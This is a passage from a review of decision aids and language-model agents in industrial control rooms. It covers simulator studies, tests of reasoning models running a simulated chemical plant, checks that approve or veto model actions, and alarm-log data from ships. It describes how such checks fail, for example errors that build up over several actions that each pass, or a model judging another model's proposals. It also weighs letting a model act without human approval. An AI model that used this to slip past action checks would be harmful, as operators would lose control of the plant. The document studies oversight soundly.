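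The outcome for the plant is a more direct measure. Abbas and colleagues recorded whether air entered the tank, the plant shut down, the reactor overheated or the plant stayed safe. Averaged over the faults, these outcomes were nearly the same with and without the aid. Participants without the aid may have had enough time to save the plant anyway, in which case a faster fault might have revealed a benefit. The result resembles that for rationalised alarms in the petrochemical simulator, where the operator's work became easier but the plant fared about the same.

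The cooling fault also shows that correct advice can be hard to use. The reinforcement-learning program kept raising and lowering its recommended setting to hold the reactor temperature, and participants could not follow it precisely while handling a flood of alarms. Aided participants became less accurate and reported a higher workload in this phase. Abbas and colleagues suggest making the recommendations account for human delay, or letting the software make the adjustments after the operator agrees. With the second option, the operator would approve one handover of control instead of dozens of settings, so she would have to judge in advance whether to trust the software with the reactor.

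### Workload and physical signs

After each fault, participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and their own performance. The overall score did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did mental demand. Only frustration was lower with the aid, with a *p*-value (the chance of finding a difference at least that large if the aid had no effect) of 0.02 or 0.04 depending on the statistical test. Among seven comparisons (the six ratings and the total), one value this low could easily arise by chance, and the usual correction for seven tests would require a value below 0.007. These results do not support the statement in Mietkiewicz and colleagues' abstract that the aid can reduce cognitive workload.

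The 2025 paper by Mietkiewicz and colleagues uses physical measures because people may not judge their own workload well. Pupils widen with mental effort, and during critical alarms they averaged about 3.3 millimetres in aided participants, compared with 3.5 to 3.6 in the others (*p* = 0.003). Three other measures showed no significant difference. Pulse was about eight beats a minute lower with the aid, but the *p*-value was 0.148 once the analysis accounted for each person's baseline. Skin temperature had a *p*-value of 0.633, and skin conductance, which rises with sweating, did not differ significantly in any of the three faults.

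The pupil result is less secure than 0.003 suggests. The degrees of freedom in the analysis correspond to 91 readings, and the model treats them as independent although most people contributed one reading for each fault. A person with small pupils in one run tends to have small pupils in the next. Such repetition reduces the effective number of readings to roughly

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of readings, *m* the number per person and *r* the correlation between one person's readings. The analysis adjusts for baseline pupil size, which removes some of the correlation, but nobody knows how much remains. If *r* were still 0.5, the 91 readings would be worth about 46, and the *p*-value would rise to about 0.04. That would be weak evidence for one of four physical measures.

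Pupils also shrink in bright light. Eye-tracking maps from Abbas and colleagues show that aided participants spent more time looking at the advice box. If the box was brighter than the plant diagrams, their pupils could have been smaller for that reason alone. Researchers could test this by showing an equally bright box with no useful content to the unaided group.

### Situation awareness

The experiment's clearest warning is that the aid may reduce situation awareness, although the result depended on how the researchers measured it. When participants rated their own awareness after each fault, the groups did not differ significantly. The experimenters also asked three questions while the plant was running and scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the aided group scored significantly lower overall. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who work through the full procedures take longer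 but understand the situation better.

The two groups answered different questions. Unaided participants had to say which of two alarms needed checking first and why, while aided participants had to say what the AI system was about. In the next question, unaided participants had to say why an alarm was active and what they intended to do, while aided participants had to say what the advice was and whether it was clear. A lower score on such questions might reflect the different wording.

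After acting, both groups answered the same final question about what would now change in the plant and why. Aided participants scored significantly lower here too, so differences in question wording cannot explain the whole result. The experimenters knew who had the aid, however, and this may have influenced the scoring. If the finding holds, people who took the right action on advice were less able to predict what that action would do. In the earlier example of the stuck cooling valve, such an operator would open the bypass without realising how much load this puts on the pump.

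Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract and conclusion that the aid increased situation awareness, but their results show lower scores with the aid on both the self-ratings and the spoken questions.

Another result in their paper seems to contradict the group comparison. Among aided participants, those who kept closer to the recommended settings scored higher on the spoken questions and recovered the plant sooner. Following the advice may have helped them keep track of events. Alternatively, capable participants may have done well at everything, while those who lost track of the plant also lost track of the advice. The correlation is consistent with both explanations, but an experimenter could distinguish them by randomly assigning some participants to enter every recommended setting and others to choose their own settings within the recommended range.

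### Missing the advice or dropping it

Participants did not always use correct advice when they had it. *Lessons Learnt* lists the errors observed but gives no counts, so it does not show how common they were. Some participants missed the advice when it appeared, and some skipped essential steps and failed to solve the problem. At first there was no acknowledgement button, so participants had no confirmation of what they had done, and some gave up on the advice in frustration and went back to the procedures. Once the button was added, many forgot to press it.

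The aid's advice was a shortened version of material in the on-screen procedures. Participants who tried to follow both at once sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped using the aid. Amazu and colleagues conclude that the overlap confused people and reduced their trust. A link from each piece of advice to the matching step of the procedure might have shown participants that the two agreed. Amazu and colleagues recommend a similar link for alarms, with a double-click opening the right procedure.

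Another problem was that the pressure took time to respond after a participant changed the nitrogen flow. Some participants took the delay as a sign that their action had failed, abandoned the recommended steps and tried others, some of them wrong. An aid that can predict the pressure ten minutes ahead could also display when the reading should begin to recover, so that operators could tell a slow response from bad advice.

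Eye-tracking maps in the study by Abbas and colleagues show that some participants looked almost only at the aid's advice, some used only the procedures, and others compared the two. People who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures. One participant, whose familiarity with the industry was 4 out of 5, worked from the procedures, failed, and afterwards gave the aid a higher trust rating than a participant who had used it successfully. Abbas and colleagues think this person believed the advice would have led to a better result. A trust survey would not have revealed that this participant was ignoring the aid.

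Many participants relied on the on-screen procedures instead of the advice. Some turned to the aid only when they realised they did not have time to work through a procedure. Amazu and colleagues think this is the best use for it, and they recommend hiding the advice at first so that operators rely on their own judgement and open it when they need help. But the gain in speed came from early advice that appeared automatically, and an operator who has not noticed a fault has no reason to ask for help with it. Showing the early warning at once and hiding only the recommended action might preserve most of the gain, though the experiment did not test this.

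Supervisors' instructions had the same problem. During the cooling fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and leave the others, but none of them did. The other alarms evidently drew attention despite the supervisor's instruction, so an AI-generated ranking may have little effect if low-ranked alarms continue to sound.

### The advice was never deliberately wrong

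The aid's first suggestion did not always solve the problem, which is normal when narrowing down a fault, and the aid then corrected it. In the nitrogen-supply fault, it first diagnosed a failed controller. Ten seconds later, when the flow had not recovered, it diagnosed a problem with the main supply and recommended the backup. In the cooling fault, it first suggested adjusting the water flow by hand and, when this did not help, calling the supervisor.

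None of the papers describes a run in which the researchers made the aid give persistently wrong advice. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built the diagrams for the same three faults used in the test, including a small diagram made only for the cooling fault. Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended settings as optimal and measured participants' errors as the distance between the participants' settings and the recommended ones, so overriding the aid counted as an error even if the participant had found a better setting.

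The experiment can therefore show whether people miss or reject good advice, but not whether they recognise bad advice. Agreeing with this aid most of the time would have been a success, but agreeing as often with a faulty aid could destroy the tank.

Researchers could easily add a test of bad advice to this simulator. Suppose the nitrogen flow meter sticks at a low reading while the real flow stays at its normal value of about 4 cubic metres an hour. An aid that relies on the meter might diagnose a failed controller and recommend a manual flow of 5.6, which would push the pressure too high. The participant could detect the error from the pressure, which would not have fallen. Researchers could then record whether participants checked the pressure before acting, whether they rejected the advice, and, if they followed it, how soon they reversed the change. They would also need runs with correct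 advice, since otherwise a participant who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Results also depend on who takes part. Students with an hour's training may follow bad advice because they do not know how the plant should behave. Licensed operators would know, but expertise may not be enough, since the pilots shut down an engine on a false fire message despite their training. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experiment used professional crews but tested processing by written rules. The formaldehyde experiment tested a partly learned aid, but with few experienced operators and no deliberately faulty advice. A plant manager cannot infer from the two experiments how a licensed crew would respond to a faulty learned system.

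### Predicting who will fail

A plant could offer extra help if a model predicted that an operator was about to lose control. Abbas and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model, the type described earlier for naming faults from alarm sequences, to predict failure. Its inputs were the plant's readings, the alarm log and the participant's actions, such as opening procedures and switching controls to manual. The model sorted each second of a run into one of three hidden states, one of which appeared only in runs that ended in failure. Abbas and colleagues report 95.8% accuracy during the alarm flood in the cooling fault, and in some runs the warning came well before the failure.

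Getting 46 of 48 predictions right would give that figure. It is very uncertain with so few people, and Abbas and colleagues leave a live test with new participants to future work. They also identified the "failure" state by comparing the model's output with what had happened to each participant, and a model can fit known results much better than it predicts new ones.

The model's accuracy also does not show that the warning came from the operator's behaviour. A rising reactor temperature is one sign that the reactor may overheat, and an ordinary trend alarm can detect it. To find out what the behavioural data add, researchers would have to compare the full model with one that uses only the plant's readings.

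*Managing the unexpected*, the 2025 paper by the same research group, looks for useful predictors in the logs from all four groups. One method is stepwise logistic regression, which adds or removes measures one at a time and estimates the probability of a correct response from those that remain. The other is a network of probabilities like the one inside the aid. Control systems already record these logs, whereas operators may find eye trackers or electrode caps too intrusive for daily work.

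A plant would still have to decide how to act on the prediction. Abbas and colleagues propose that the software could request control when it predicts that the operator will fail. She would then have to approve the request when, by the model's prediction, she is least able to assess it. They also consider warning her supervisor instead, which would spare her the extra task but raise ethical questions about disclosing her condition.

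### How repeated exposure complicates the results

Each aided participant used the aid during all three faults and had formed an opinion of it by the last one. All participants faced the faults in the same order, from easiest to hardest. A change in behaviour between the pressure-control fault and the cooling fault could therefore come from difficulty, practice, tiredness or growing trust, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

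Amazu and colleagues have this problem when they interpret participants' ratings of the procedures. In the group with AI, the average rating fell from 4.3 after the pressure-control fault to 3.1 after the cooling fault, which they take as a sign that people had come to depend more on the AI. But the average also fell, from 4.2 to 3.3, in the group that had the same on-screen procedures without AI. The cooling fault was harder, which is enough to explain most of the decline.

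Varying the order of the faults would separate the effect of their difficulty from the effect of practice. Neither this nor switching the aid on and off for the same operator would remove the effect of earlier advice. An operator who has watched the aid trace a low nitrogen flow to a failed controller may recognise the next such failure without help. She then does better in her unaided runs because of the earlier advice, and the aid's benefit looks smaller than it is. If she has instead stopped practising diagnosis because the aid does it for her, she does worse in her unaided runs and the benefit looks larger than it is.

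Researchers can avoid both distortions by comparing only each person's first run, but they then measure how people react to a new tool. An operator in a plant may have used hers for a year. A better design gives separate groups different experience with the aid, then gives them all the same wrong advice. Reichenbach and colleagues did this by comparing people who had seen five correct diagnoses with people who had seen 20, but even 20 in a single session are much less experience than months of shifts in which the aid has been right every time.

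## Tests of language models that summarise and diagnose alarms

In the formaldehyde experiment, a learned program supplied one number, and engineers had built the rest of the advice by hand. A language model can supply all of it, from the diagnosis to the recommended action. Some researchers test such models on a simulated plant with no human operator, while others give the model's text to people and record how they use it. A model can do well on the first kind of test and still be of little use in a control room, because a correct diagnosis helps only if the operator reads it, believes it and has time to act on it.

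### A reasoning model in charge of a simulated plant

In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) connected language models to the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. These were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They had no training on this plant and were given no worked examples.

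Basic controllers hold each pressure, temperature and level in the plant near a target. The published control scheme adds two protective functions, one that corrects the mix of reactants and one that cuts production as the plant nears a safety limit. Alhazmi switched both off, so that some disturbances would shut the plant down, and let the model switch them back on.

The test had 13 scenarios, each run three times with different measurement noise, for 39 runs of up to 48 simulated hours. In five scenarios, basic control is enough and the model should do nothing. In another five, the reactor pressure rises under basic control until the plant shuts down. In the last three, the plant has to change to a product grade that basic control cannot reach. A run succeeded if the plant stayed within its safety limits without shutting down.

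| Control | Successful runs (of 39) | Runs in which the model named a correct cause at some point | Proposals rejected by fixed checks | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control alone | 24 | – | – | – |
| Basic control with both protective functions | 39 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, more reasoning | 39 | 85% | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, less reasoning | 38 | 82% | 10 | $1.31 |
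| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 77% | 27 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 74% | 13 | $0.07 |

Basic control failed in all 15 dangerous runs. Sonnet-5 with more reasoning, the main setup, kept the plant running and named the cause in all 15. It also ran the plant cautiously, feeding in about 19% less of one reactant than the engineered control scheme did in the same runs.

In each run, software called the model when a new alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times in total. Each time, the model returned one diagnosis from a list of twelve and one action. None of the models could move a valve, but each could change one of nine controller targets, switch on a protective function, start one of four procedures that engineers had approved in advance (such as a 25% production cut), order a shutdown, or do nothing.

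A separate program then checked the action. It first applied fixed limits on the size and frequency of the model's changes. For new targets and protective functions, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action. It rejected an action that would cause a shutdown that doing nothing would avoid, bring a shutdown forward by more than six minutes, or leave too little margin on pressure or temperature when doing nothing would leave more. After a rejection, the model received the reasons and could revise its proposal once.

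In one run, a disturbance upset the reactant mix, and the reactor-pressure alarm sounded after 2.9 hours. The model tested the reactant correction in a simulator, named a feed-composition problem as the cause and proposed switching the correction on, which the software did three minutes after the alarm. The model later cut production and adjusted the reactor level. The plant ran for the full 48 hours, whereas under basic control it shut down after about six.

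Alhazmi then repeated the 39 runs of the main setup without any checks, and all 39 succeeded again, so the model's good results did not depend on a program that filtered out its bad ideas. But Alhazmi removed the checks only for the main setup, which had produced three rejected proposals. The effect that GLM-5.2's 27 rejected proposals would have had on the plant is unknown.

The checks also failed to stop the three shutdowns that occurred in the 156 runs with models. Sonnet-5 with less reasoning wrongly attributed a reactant imbalance to a sticking valve, and a vessel overfilled. With more reasoning, the same model identified the right cause under identical conditions and kept the plant running. GLM-5.2 caused one shutdown by intervening in a disturbance that would have corrected itself. In its other run that ended in a shutdown, it began with the right diagnosis and action, then changed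 its diagnosis to a loss of feed that had not happened. Both GLM-5.2 failures built up over several actions, each of which passed the check.

### How much the diagnoses prove

Alhazmi also tested a fixed table of rules, such as cutting production when the pressure is critical. Given the same information, available actions and checks, the table kept the plant within its limits as well as the model did. Switching on the protective functions in time was enough to survive these disturbances, and the table could do that without a language model. Alhazmi therefore sees the model's advantage in diagnosis, where it named the cause in all 15 dangerous runs and the table did so in two.

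That comparison makes the model look better than it should, because the table reacts to alarm limits and was not designed to diagnose faults. A fairer comparison would be with a program built to identify faults, such as the hidden Markov model that Venkidasalapathy and Kravaris tested on the same simulated plant.

The 15 runs also vary little. Four of the five dangerous scenarios involve the same reactant imbalance, at different severities or combined with something else, and the fifth is a loss of feed. A program that always answered "feed-composition upset" would probably have scored 12 out of 15.

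The scoring was generous too. A run counted as correct if the model named the right cause on any of its calls, whatever it said on the others. Someone who picked at random from the list of twelve causes on each of twelve calls would be right at least once about 65% of the time. Alhazmi reports that accuracy is consistently lower when only the final diagnosis counts. An operator would see each diagnosis as it arrived. If the screen showed a valve as the cause at 3:00 and the reactant mix at 3:15, she would have to decide which to believe, and she couldn't use the score of 15 out of 15 to choose between them.

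### A number missing from the state summary

Software condensed the raw measurements into a summary of the plant's state, and the models received this summary instead of the measurements. It listed active alarms, recent trends, readings that were inconsistent with each other, and how long each variable would take to reach its safety limit. For production targets, it gave only the target and the measured value.

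When an operator ordered the product grade lowered from 54 to 40 and nothing went wrong, the main model took no action in any of the three runs. The grade settled 13.6 percentage points from its target. Alhazmi then added the difference between target and measurement to the summary. With this addition, the model corrected the grade in all nine product-change runs, and the average error fell from 4.8 points to 0.3.

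Both numbers had been in the summary from the start, and the model only had to subtract one from the other. It evidently responded to what the summary presented as a problem, so the engineers who choose its contents also influence which problems the model will act on. Alhazmi could find the gap because the test scenarios included a grade change. In a working plant, an omission like this might go unnoticed until the first fault that depends on it.

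### Checking a language model's actions

*OperAItor* tests more kinds of checks, on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone. Its 20 scenarios contain one to three faults each, including failed pumps, a leaking vessel and a pressure sensor that reads too low. Without an agent, the plant stops in 18 of them. The researchers tried four small language models with five ways of approving actions.

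One arrangement accepted any command the language model proposed, as long as the plant's interface could carry it out. In another, a second call to the same model judged the proposed command. A third simulated the next 30 minutes of the plant's operation. A fourth applied written rules that required the model to cite evidence from a trusted record, name the hazard and follow the operating procedure. The model's own diagnosis did not count as evidence. The last combined these rules with a simulation.

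| Model | No check | Second model call | Simulation | Written rules | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions only at new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers are plant stops out of 20. The written rules helped the weakest model most, but part of the gain may have come from the form the model had to fill in, which could have steered it towards a usable command. The least useful check was having a language model judge a language model's proposals. It made two of the five setups worse, which would be expected if the proposer and judge make the same mistakes. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops could be due to chance.

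Some agents produced a worse outcome than doing nothing would have. When the reflux drum, a vessel that collects condensed liquid, began to leak at minute 10, an unchecked agent lowered the drum's target level. The controllers then drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped at about minute 23 instead of minute 46. In follow-up trials on six failed scenarios, the researchers gave the models an operating manual and more process description, but results did not improve consistently. Alhazmi's model did improve after one line was added. This may be because the line stated the problem directly, while a manual leaves the model to work it out, though the models and plants also differed.

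The diagnoses were good but not reliable enough for a summary that names a single cause. When the monitoring software first confirmed a fault, a simple program ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. Each ranked a true fault in its top three in every scenario, so an operator shown three candidates would always have seen a correct one but would have had to choose among them.

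The simulated clock stopped while the agents worked, so delays that would matter in the fastest faults did not affect the simulated plant. After the reflux pump fails, the plant stops in 6.9 minutes, and the monitoring software needs up to two minutes to confirm the fault. That can leave only about 294 seconds for a decision. With the simulation check, Qwen3 averaged 336 seconds per decision and Mistral 405, so an average decision from either model would then have come too late on the hardware the researchers used. GPT-5 nano with written rules took 28 seconds.

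### Finding alarms and explaining faults

Operators may want a language model for a simpler job, such as finding past alarms. In *From Logs to Insights in the Pulp & Paper Industry*, Santoso, Wijaya and colleagues (2025) tested three small models that turn a plain-English request into a search filter, which then retrieves entries from a paper mill's log. The log held 16,843 alarms from fifteen half-hour periods, or about 370 every ten minutes across the recorded system.

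The researchers wrote 30 requests, such as "What alarms occurred in area 45", and the correct filter for each. The best model, CodeLlama-7B, matched the correct filter exactly in 80% of cases, and the worst in 60%. Flaws in the test caused some of the mismatches. One request asks for events between 1 pm and 3 pm without naming a day, but its correct filter specifies 1 July 2024, a date that appears only in the previous request, so a model that asked which day the operator meant would have been marked wrong.

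Santoso and colleagues scored the filters but not the alarms that the operator would see. The benchmark therefore tests how well models understand short requests and does not test how well they summarise a flood of alarms. A filter with the wrong area number can return irrelevant alarms, or the message "Nothing was found", which an operator could easily take to mean that no alarm had sounded. Printing the filter in plain words above the results would let the operator catch a wrong area or date.

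Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes a system at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States that uses a language model only to explain a diagnosis made by other software. A program called PRO-AID compares plant measurements with physics-based models and uses the mismatches to calculate the probability of each fault. A second program, the symbolic engine, records the reasoning in a fixed structure and limits what the language model can write. The language model then puts the result into ordinary sentences and answers operators' questions.

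Under this arrangement, an engineer can inspect the diagnosis without trusting the language model. According to Enlit World, Argonne's engineers tested the system at a facility for components of sodium-cooled reactors, where it found a faulty sensor and explained the problem to operators. The engineers regard this as evidence that people can trust the system in complex settings, but one faulty sensor is weak evidence. The laboratory claims that the structure eliminates invented statements, which is plausible for statements about the fault, but the text could still leave out something important. For example, if PRO-AID put the probability of a sensor fault at 60% and of a real leak at 30%, the language model could mention only the sensor without saying anything false.

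### People who work from summaries

The closest studies of people using such summaries come from office work. The participants were not machine operators and had no running plant to monitor while they read.

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, studied 18 security analysts at Google and 50 real incidents, such as malware infections and stolen passwords. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised each incident from the investigators' notes. Fifteen of the analysts read the notes and then compared the model's summary with the one a colleague had written at the time, without being told which was which.

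The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They said the model's summary contained factual errors in 42% of cases, compared with 4% for the human summary, and left out important details in 35%. But in 41% of comparisons, they praised the model's summary for being more complete. The model's instructions to write two or three sentences and avoid technical words may have contributed to the problems.

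In the next part, analysts edited the model's drafts, changing a median of 27% of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. Two other analysts preferred the edited drafts to the original human summaries in 116 of 150 comparisons.

That last result is less favourable to the model than it looks. Colleagues had written the originals during real incidents, perhaps in a hurry, while the participants wrote theirs for a study. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same sessions. The result suggests that a careful expert can produce a good summary from a model's draft. But the expert spent about four minutes on a closed incident with all the notes available, which an operator can rarely do during an alarm flood.

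One analyst objected to automating the summaries even if they were perfect, because writing them made the analyst step back, check that every question had an answer and remember the case. An operator who reads a finished account of an upset may miss the chance to do this. That would be consistent with the lower situation awareness of aided participants in the formaldehyde simulator.

Ekström, Rhedin Stam and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Lessons*, watched eight engineers at Volvo Cars trace real test failures in car software. The engineers had a GPT-4o summary of the log in five of the ten sessions. Each search was limited to an hour. The logs were as large as 727 megabytes, so the summarising tool split them into pieces, had the model summarise each piece and then had it merge the summaries.

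| Median rating (0–100) | With summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 63 | 58.5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 70 |
| Time pressure | 40 | 30 |
| Effort | 65 | 30 |
| Frustration | 20 | 30 |
| Own performance | 70 | 70 |

With so few participants, these differences are only suggestive. The interviews help explain why a summary might add work. Several engineers read it once at the start and never went back, and some needed a reminder that it existed. For them it was one more document to read before their usual search. The model also treated every message as equally important. One engineer recognised an "error" in the summary as normal behaviour and said it might have misled a less experienced colleague.

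Engineers who had the model summarise a filtered log found the new version more useful. This supports tools that let the user narrow the question, although an operator who filters the log herself has already decided where the fault is likely to be.

Another engineer thought a bad summary could do little harm, since he would have to do the job anyway. That is true only if he does the whole job. The students and pilots who followed wrong cues in the laboratory could also have checked them. Splitting a log into pieces adds another risk, because the model can drop a message that looks harmless in its own piece but matters in combination with a message in another.

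### A summary that leaves out one alarm

An invented example from a ship shows how much difference one missing alarm can make. A pipe that carries sea water to the engine coolers splits. Over the next few minutes the engine control room receives 60 alarms, most of them repeats or consequences of poor cooling. A language model summarises them: "Little sea water is reaching the engine coolers. The engine's cooling water is warming and will reach the automatic slowdown limit in about nine minutes. Starting the standby pump would increase the flow."

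Every sentence in the summary is true, but it omits one important alarm, for a high water level in the bilge, the lowest part of the hull, where leaks collect. An engineer who reads only the summary starts the second pump, which floods the engine room faster. Reading the bilge alarm would lead the engineer to suspect a split pipe and isolate it.

Suppose the summary had instead contained a false statement, such as "the sea-water pump has stopped". The statement names the pump, so the engineer can check its indicator and see that it is running. When the summary omits the bilge alarm, she finds nothing that contradicts it, because the flow is low, the temperature is rising, and the standby pump is available, just as she has read.

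Checking a summary for omissions also takes longer than checking what it states. The operator can compare three sentences with the instruments in about 30 seconds, at ten seconds each. To be sure that nothing is missing, she has to read all 60 alarms, which takes five minutes at five seconds each. That is more than half the time she has, and the summary was meant to spare her that reading.

Checking a random sample of the omitted alarms would not save her much work. If the summary accounts for 12 of the alarms, it leaves out 48, and 47 of those omissions are correct. If she opens ten of the 48, she has a 21% chance of finding the bilge alarm, and she still has to recognise that it belongs in the summary. She can identify a false statement by comparing it with the log, but every summary leaves out part of the log, so only someone who understands the situation can tell which omissions are mistakes.

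The security analysts' results fit this account. The analysts had to add at least a little detail to 72% of the model's drafts and correct at least one fact in 59%, so missing detail was more common than factual error. Yet Kramer and colleagues found that the analysts worried mainly about false statements and less about omissions. The figure of 35% for summaries with reported omissions may be too low, because it includes only the gaps that analysts noticed. The analysts were also comparing two summaries of the same incident, so a detail in one could reveal a gap in the other. Operators usually have only one summary and can't make this comparison.

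Ordinary software can find some omissions that people miss. Each alarm has an identifier, so a program can require the model to cite the alarms behind its summary and then list any that the model did not cite. A list of 48 would be useless during an upset, so the program could show only the high-priority alarms, or those from equipment that the summary never mentions. In the ship's case, the second rule would produce a very short list that includes the bilge alarm. This check would not catch a misread alarm, since a model can cite the bilge alarm and still wrongly dismiss it as a faulty float switch.

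### Advising the operator or acting alone

If a model can diagnose a fault and choose the remedy, engineers have to decide whether it should tell the operator or act by itself. Alhazmi argues that a model can now do this work without a human in the loop, provided its possible actions are limited and another program checks them.

The best argument for letting the model act on its own is that people can fail to follow correct advice or to reject wrong actions. In the formaldehyde simulator, participants had the correct settings on the screen but could not keep up with them during the cooling fault. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine show that a person who must approve each action may also approve wrong ones, in which case the approval step adds delay without providing a check. Limits on the model's actions work every time, and the plant's independent safety system still shuts the process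 down if the model fails. Avoiding a shutdown also improves safety, because accidents happen disproportionately when plants stop and restart.

Unnecessary advice can also do harm where an unnecessary action would not. Across the four setups, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention, and in 41 of these the action did no serious harm. If the models had advised an operator instead of acting, the operator would have received unnecessary advice in 70% of those 60 runs. Experiments on false alarms suggest that the operator would soon have taken necessary advice less seriously.

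The argument for keeping the model as an adviser is based on what the simulation left out. In every dangerous scenario, the model's list of possible actions already included a remedy. None of the scenarios involved an artificially failed sensor or valve. In a real plant, an operator who sees odd readings can send someone to check a gauge. The program that simulated the next six hours ran without information about the true disturbance, and in the longer failures it approved actions that later contributed to a shutdown. Alhazmi concedes that operators' knowledge of their own plant is most valuable when the plant stops behaving like its model. If the language model handled all the ordinary upsets, operators would also be left with only the strangest ones and have less practice for them.

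Whether an operator should approve the model's actions or let it act alone depends largely on how often the model is wrong. Three of the 156 runs with models ended in a shutdown, and basic control alone would have shut the plant down in 60. Suppose that an operator had to approve every action and stopped two-thirds of the harmful ones, about the share of wrong plans that people rejected in the vehicle experiment. She would prevent two shutdowns, but she would cause as many if she refused a necessary action, or approved it too late, in just two of the 60 dangerous runs. If the model had failed in 16 runs instead of three, she would prevent ten or eleven shutdowns and could make far more mistakes before she caused as many as she prevented. A plant manager cannot learn from a simulation built around familiar faults which of these error rates to expect with unfamiliar ones.

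Alhazmi also had no human comparison group, so the study cannot show how the model compares with people. The model scored 39 out of 39, but so did a simple rule table, and a trained crew might have too. A useful experiment would give the same faults to operators alone, operators with the model's advice, and the model alone, under time pressure and with some sensors giving false readings. *OperAItor* notes that its simulator could compare people with agents if both had the same information and time.

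Until someone runs such a test, the results give engineers more reason to let written rules act than to let a language model act. The rules kept the Tennessee Eastman plant running as well as the model did, and an engineer can read them. The model also explained the fault, but this is useful only if someone reads the explanation. Argonne's design uses the language model only to explain faults, though researchers still have to measure whether its explanations help operators diagnose them better.

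## Records from plants, ships and control centres in service

The alarm log of a working ship or plant covers months of ordinary shifts, while a simulator session lasts an hour or two. It shows what the alarm system announced and which buttons people pressed, but researchers need observation and interviews to learn what people noticed and why they acted. Companies seldom publish such logs, and many of the published figures come from firms that sell alarm software or advice.

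### Alarm logs from eleven ships

The largest collection of records from ships is in Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026). Lloyd's Register, which inspects ships against technical rules, gathered more than 40 million logged events from 11 ships over more than 2,000 days. The alarms came from conventional shipboard systems, so the data show the conditions in which an alarm filter trained by machine learning would have to work, but not how well it would perform.

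*Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) reports that the engine control room of one large cruise ship received about 2,500 alarms on an average day and as many as 22,500 on the worst. Two other cruise ships, built at different shipyards, each averaged about 1,850 a day. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) gives 2,600 a day as the peak on any ship, but that is close to the first cruise ship's daily average.

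In its worst ten minutes, the quietest ship had 21 alarms and the busiest had 4,691, or nearly eight a second. The standards allow ten alarms in ten minutes. Fewer than half of the ships stayed under 30 alarms an hour, according to Marine Link's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), and 30 is five times the target for steady running. Other fleets may have more alarms, because Schliemann-Haug and colleagues chose these ships for their good safety records.

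Crews underestimated how many alarms they received. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports 105 alarms an hour on one cruise ship, where the engineers estimated 22. On another occasion, researchers counted 163 alarms on a ship's bridge during a night passage of under three hours through the Strait of Gibraltar. The officers guessed 50 to 70. Most of these alarms came from the radar and the electronic charts, while the officers navigated mainly by looking out of the windows. A manager who asks operators how many alarms they get may therefore hear only a half to a fifth of the true number.

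Crews considered fewer than 10% of alarms worth acting on. Even if missing a real problem is harmful enough to justify checking every alarm, an engineer who spent 30 seconds on each at 105 alarms an hour would have less than eight minutes of every hour for anything else.

### Silencing without acknowledging

Many engineers cope by silencing alarms without acknowledging them. The horn stops, and while the alarm remains unacknowledged, it does not sound again if the reading returns to normal and later crosses its limit. Crews do this to keep a chattering alarm from sounding repeatedly.

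Suppose water in the bilge sets off a level alarm each time the ship rolls, and an engineer silences this nuisance alarm for good reason. If a pipe leaks an hour later and the water rises, no horn will sound, and she will have unintentionally caused a missed alarm.

During one cruise-ship departure, researchers saw 42 alarms, and the watchkeeper silenced 34 of them as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The log for the same period listed 106. According to Lloyd's Register, people overlooked some of the other 64 because several alarms came at once, and the watchkeeper silenced others but never acknowledged them.

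These habits would cause problems for anyone who trained an alarm filter on the logs. If a developer treated every alarm that nobody acted on as unimportant, the filter would learn to hide alarms that a busy crew had missed.

Some ships leave their engine rooms unattended at night, so the engineers depend on the alarm system to wake them if something fails. On these ships, at least one alarm interrupted about 63% of rest periods between 10 pm and 6 am. The Maritime Executive reports that crews sometimes physically bypass alarm circuits, and that high staff turnover in one ship's engine department was blamed on its severe alarm problem.

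### Fewer alarms without new technology

A few sources usually produce a large share of the alarms. On the 11 ships, the ten most frequent alarms made up 12% to 90% of the total, and nearly 39% on average. One cruise ship's spa-pool treatment plant produced 97,215 alarms in a year, and a crew member described operators taking turns to sit and mute them.

Lloyd's Register tested how far repairs and adjustments alone could reduce alarms on a large cruise ship. Its staff analysed the ten most frequent alarms over six months and worked through them with the crew, correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning existing equipment. The first week's changes cut alarms by 21%, equivalent to 101,925 in six months, and later work removed another 121,600. Marine Link reports a total cut of almost 50% without new technology.

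The ship still had far too many alarms after the two reductions. If 101,925 alarms were 21% of the total, the ship started with about 485,000 in six months, and the reductions would leave about 60 an hour, ten times the target rate.

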